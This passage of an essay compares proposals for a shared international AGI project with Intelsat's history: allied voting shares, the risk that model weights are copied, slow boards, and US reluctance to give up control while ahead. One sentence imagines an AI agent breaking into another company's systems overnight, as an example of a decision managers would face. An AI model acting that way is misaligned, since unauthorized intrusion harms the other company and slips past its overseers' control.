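Intelsat's committee voted on which ground stations could connect, what they paid and how the next satellites would be designed. Nobody voted on individual calls, which the satellites carried all day. Allies could vote in the same way on who gets access to a model and for what purposes. But if the American armed forces and intelligence agencies had their own models, as they had their own satellites, those rules would not cover the uses that worry allies most.

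Copying is a greater difficulty. Intelsat's members owned percentages of particular satellites, which the manager could not quickly duplicate. A share in a model is worth less if someone can steal the weights or train an equal model outside the project. Intelsat's early lead lasted more than a decade, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. MacAskill therefore needs his ban on outside training, which demands far more of governments and companies than the shares do.

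A board is also slow. Intelsat's board had to meet at least four times a year, and the 60-day delay that the Europeans could force in 1965 would be half the usual lead over open-weight models. Intelsat avoided most delays by leaving daily operations to Comsat and voting only on larger matters. An AI project would have to do the same, so its managers would decide how to respond if an agent broke into another company's systems at night. Bostrom thinks the faster AI develops, the more will depend on the judgement of the people in charge, as with commanders in the field. The allies' most valuable vote might therefore be on who manages the project, which MacAskill includes among his major decisions.

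### Sharing control while ahead

All three proposals ask the United States to accept limits when it least needs to. It did so in 1964 because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink and wanted the system quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that if Washington expects its lead in AI to grow, it may refuse to give up later influence in return for an early agreement. AI companies would have to give up even more under MacAskill's plan, because they would become contractors on a technology they now own.

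An interim agreement might still be the easiest way for allies to join, but they would be unwise to copy Intelsat's. MacAskill's draft requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. It does not specify what happens if the talks fail, and by then the allies might have much less to bargain with than Europe had in 1969. They would be safer if the American majority expired on a fixed date unless the allies voted to renew it.

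Late in 2026 there was no sign that any government had taken up these plans. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published in January, states that its authors do not currently plan to continue most of the research behind MacAskill's design. Belfield had ranked his proposed partnership as the least feasible of his three options. Bostrom's proposal was the closest to reality, as he had predicted, because Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Allied pension funds might soon be able to invest in both. Neither the companies nor Washington had offered the funds a special class of votes, or any promise about what would happen to their investment if the government intervened.
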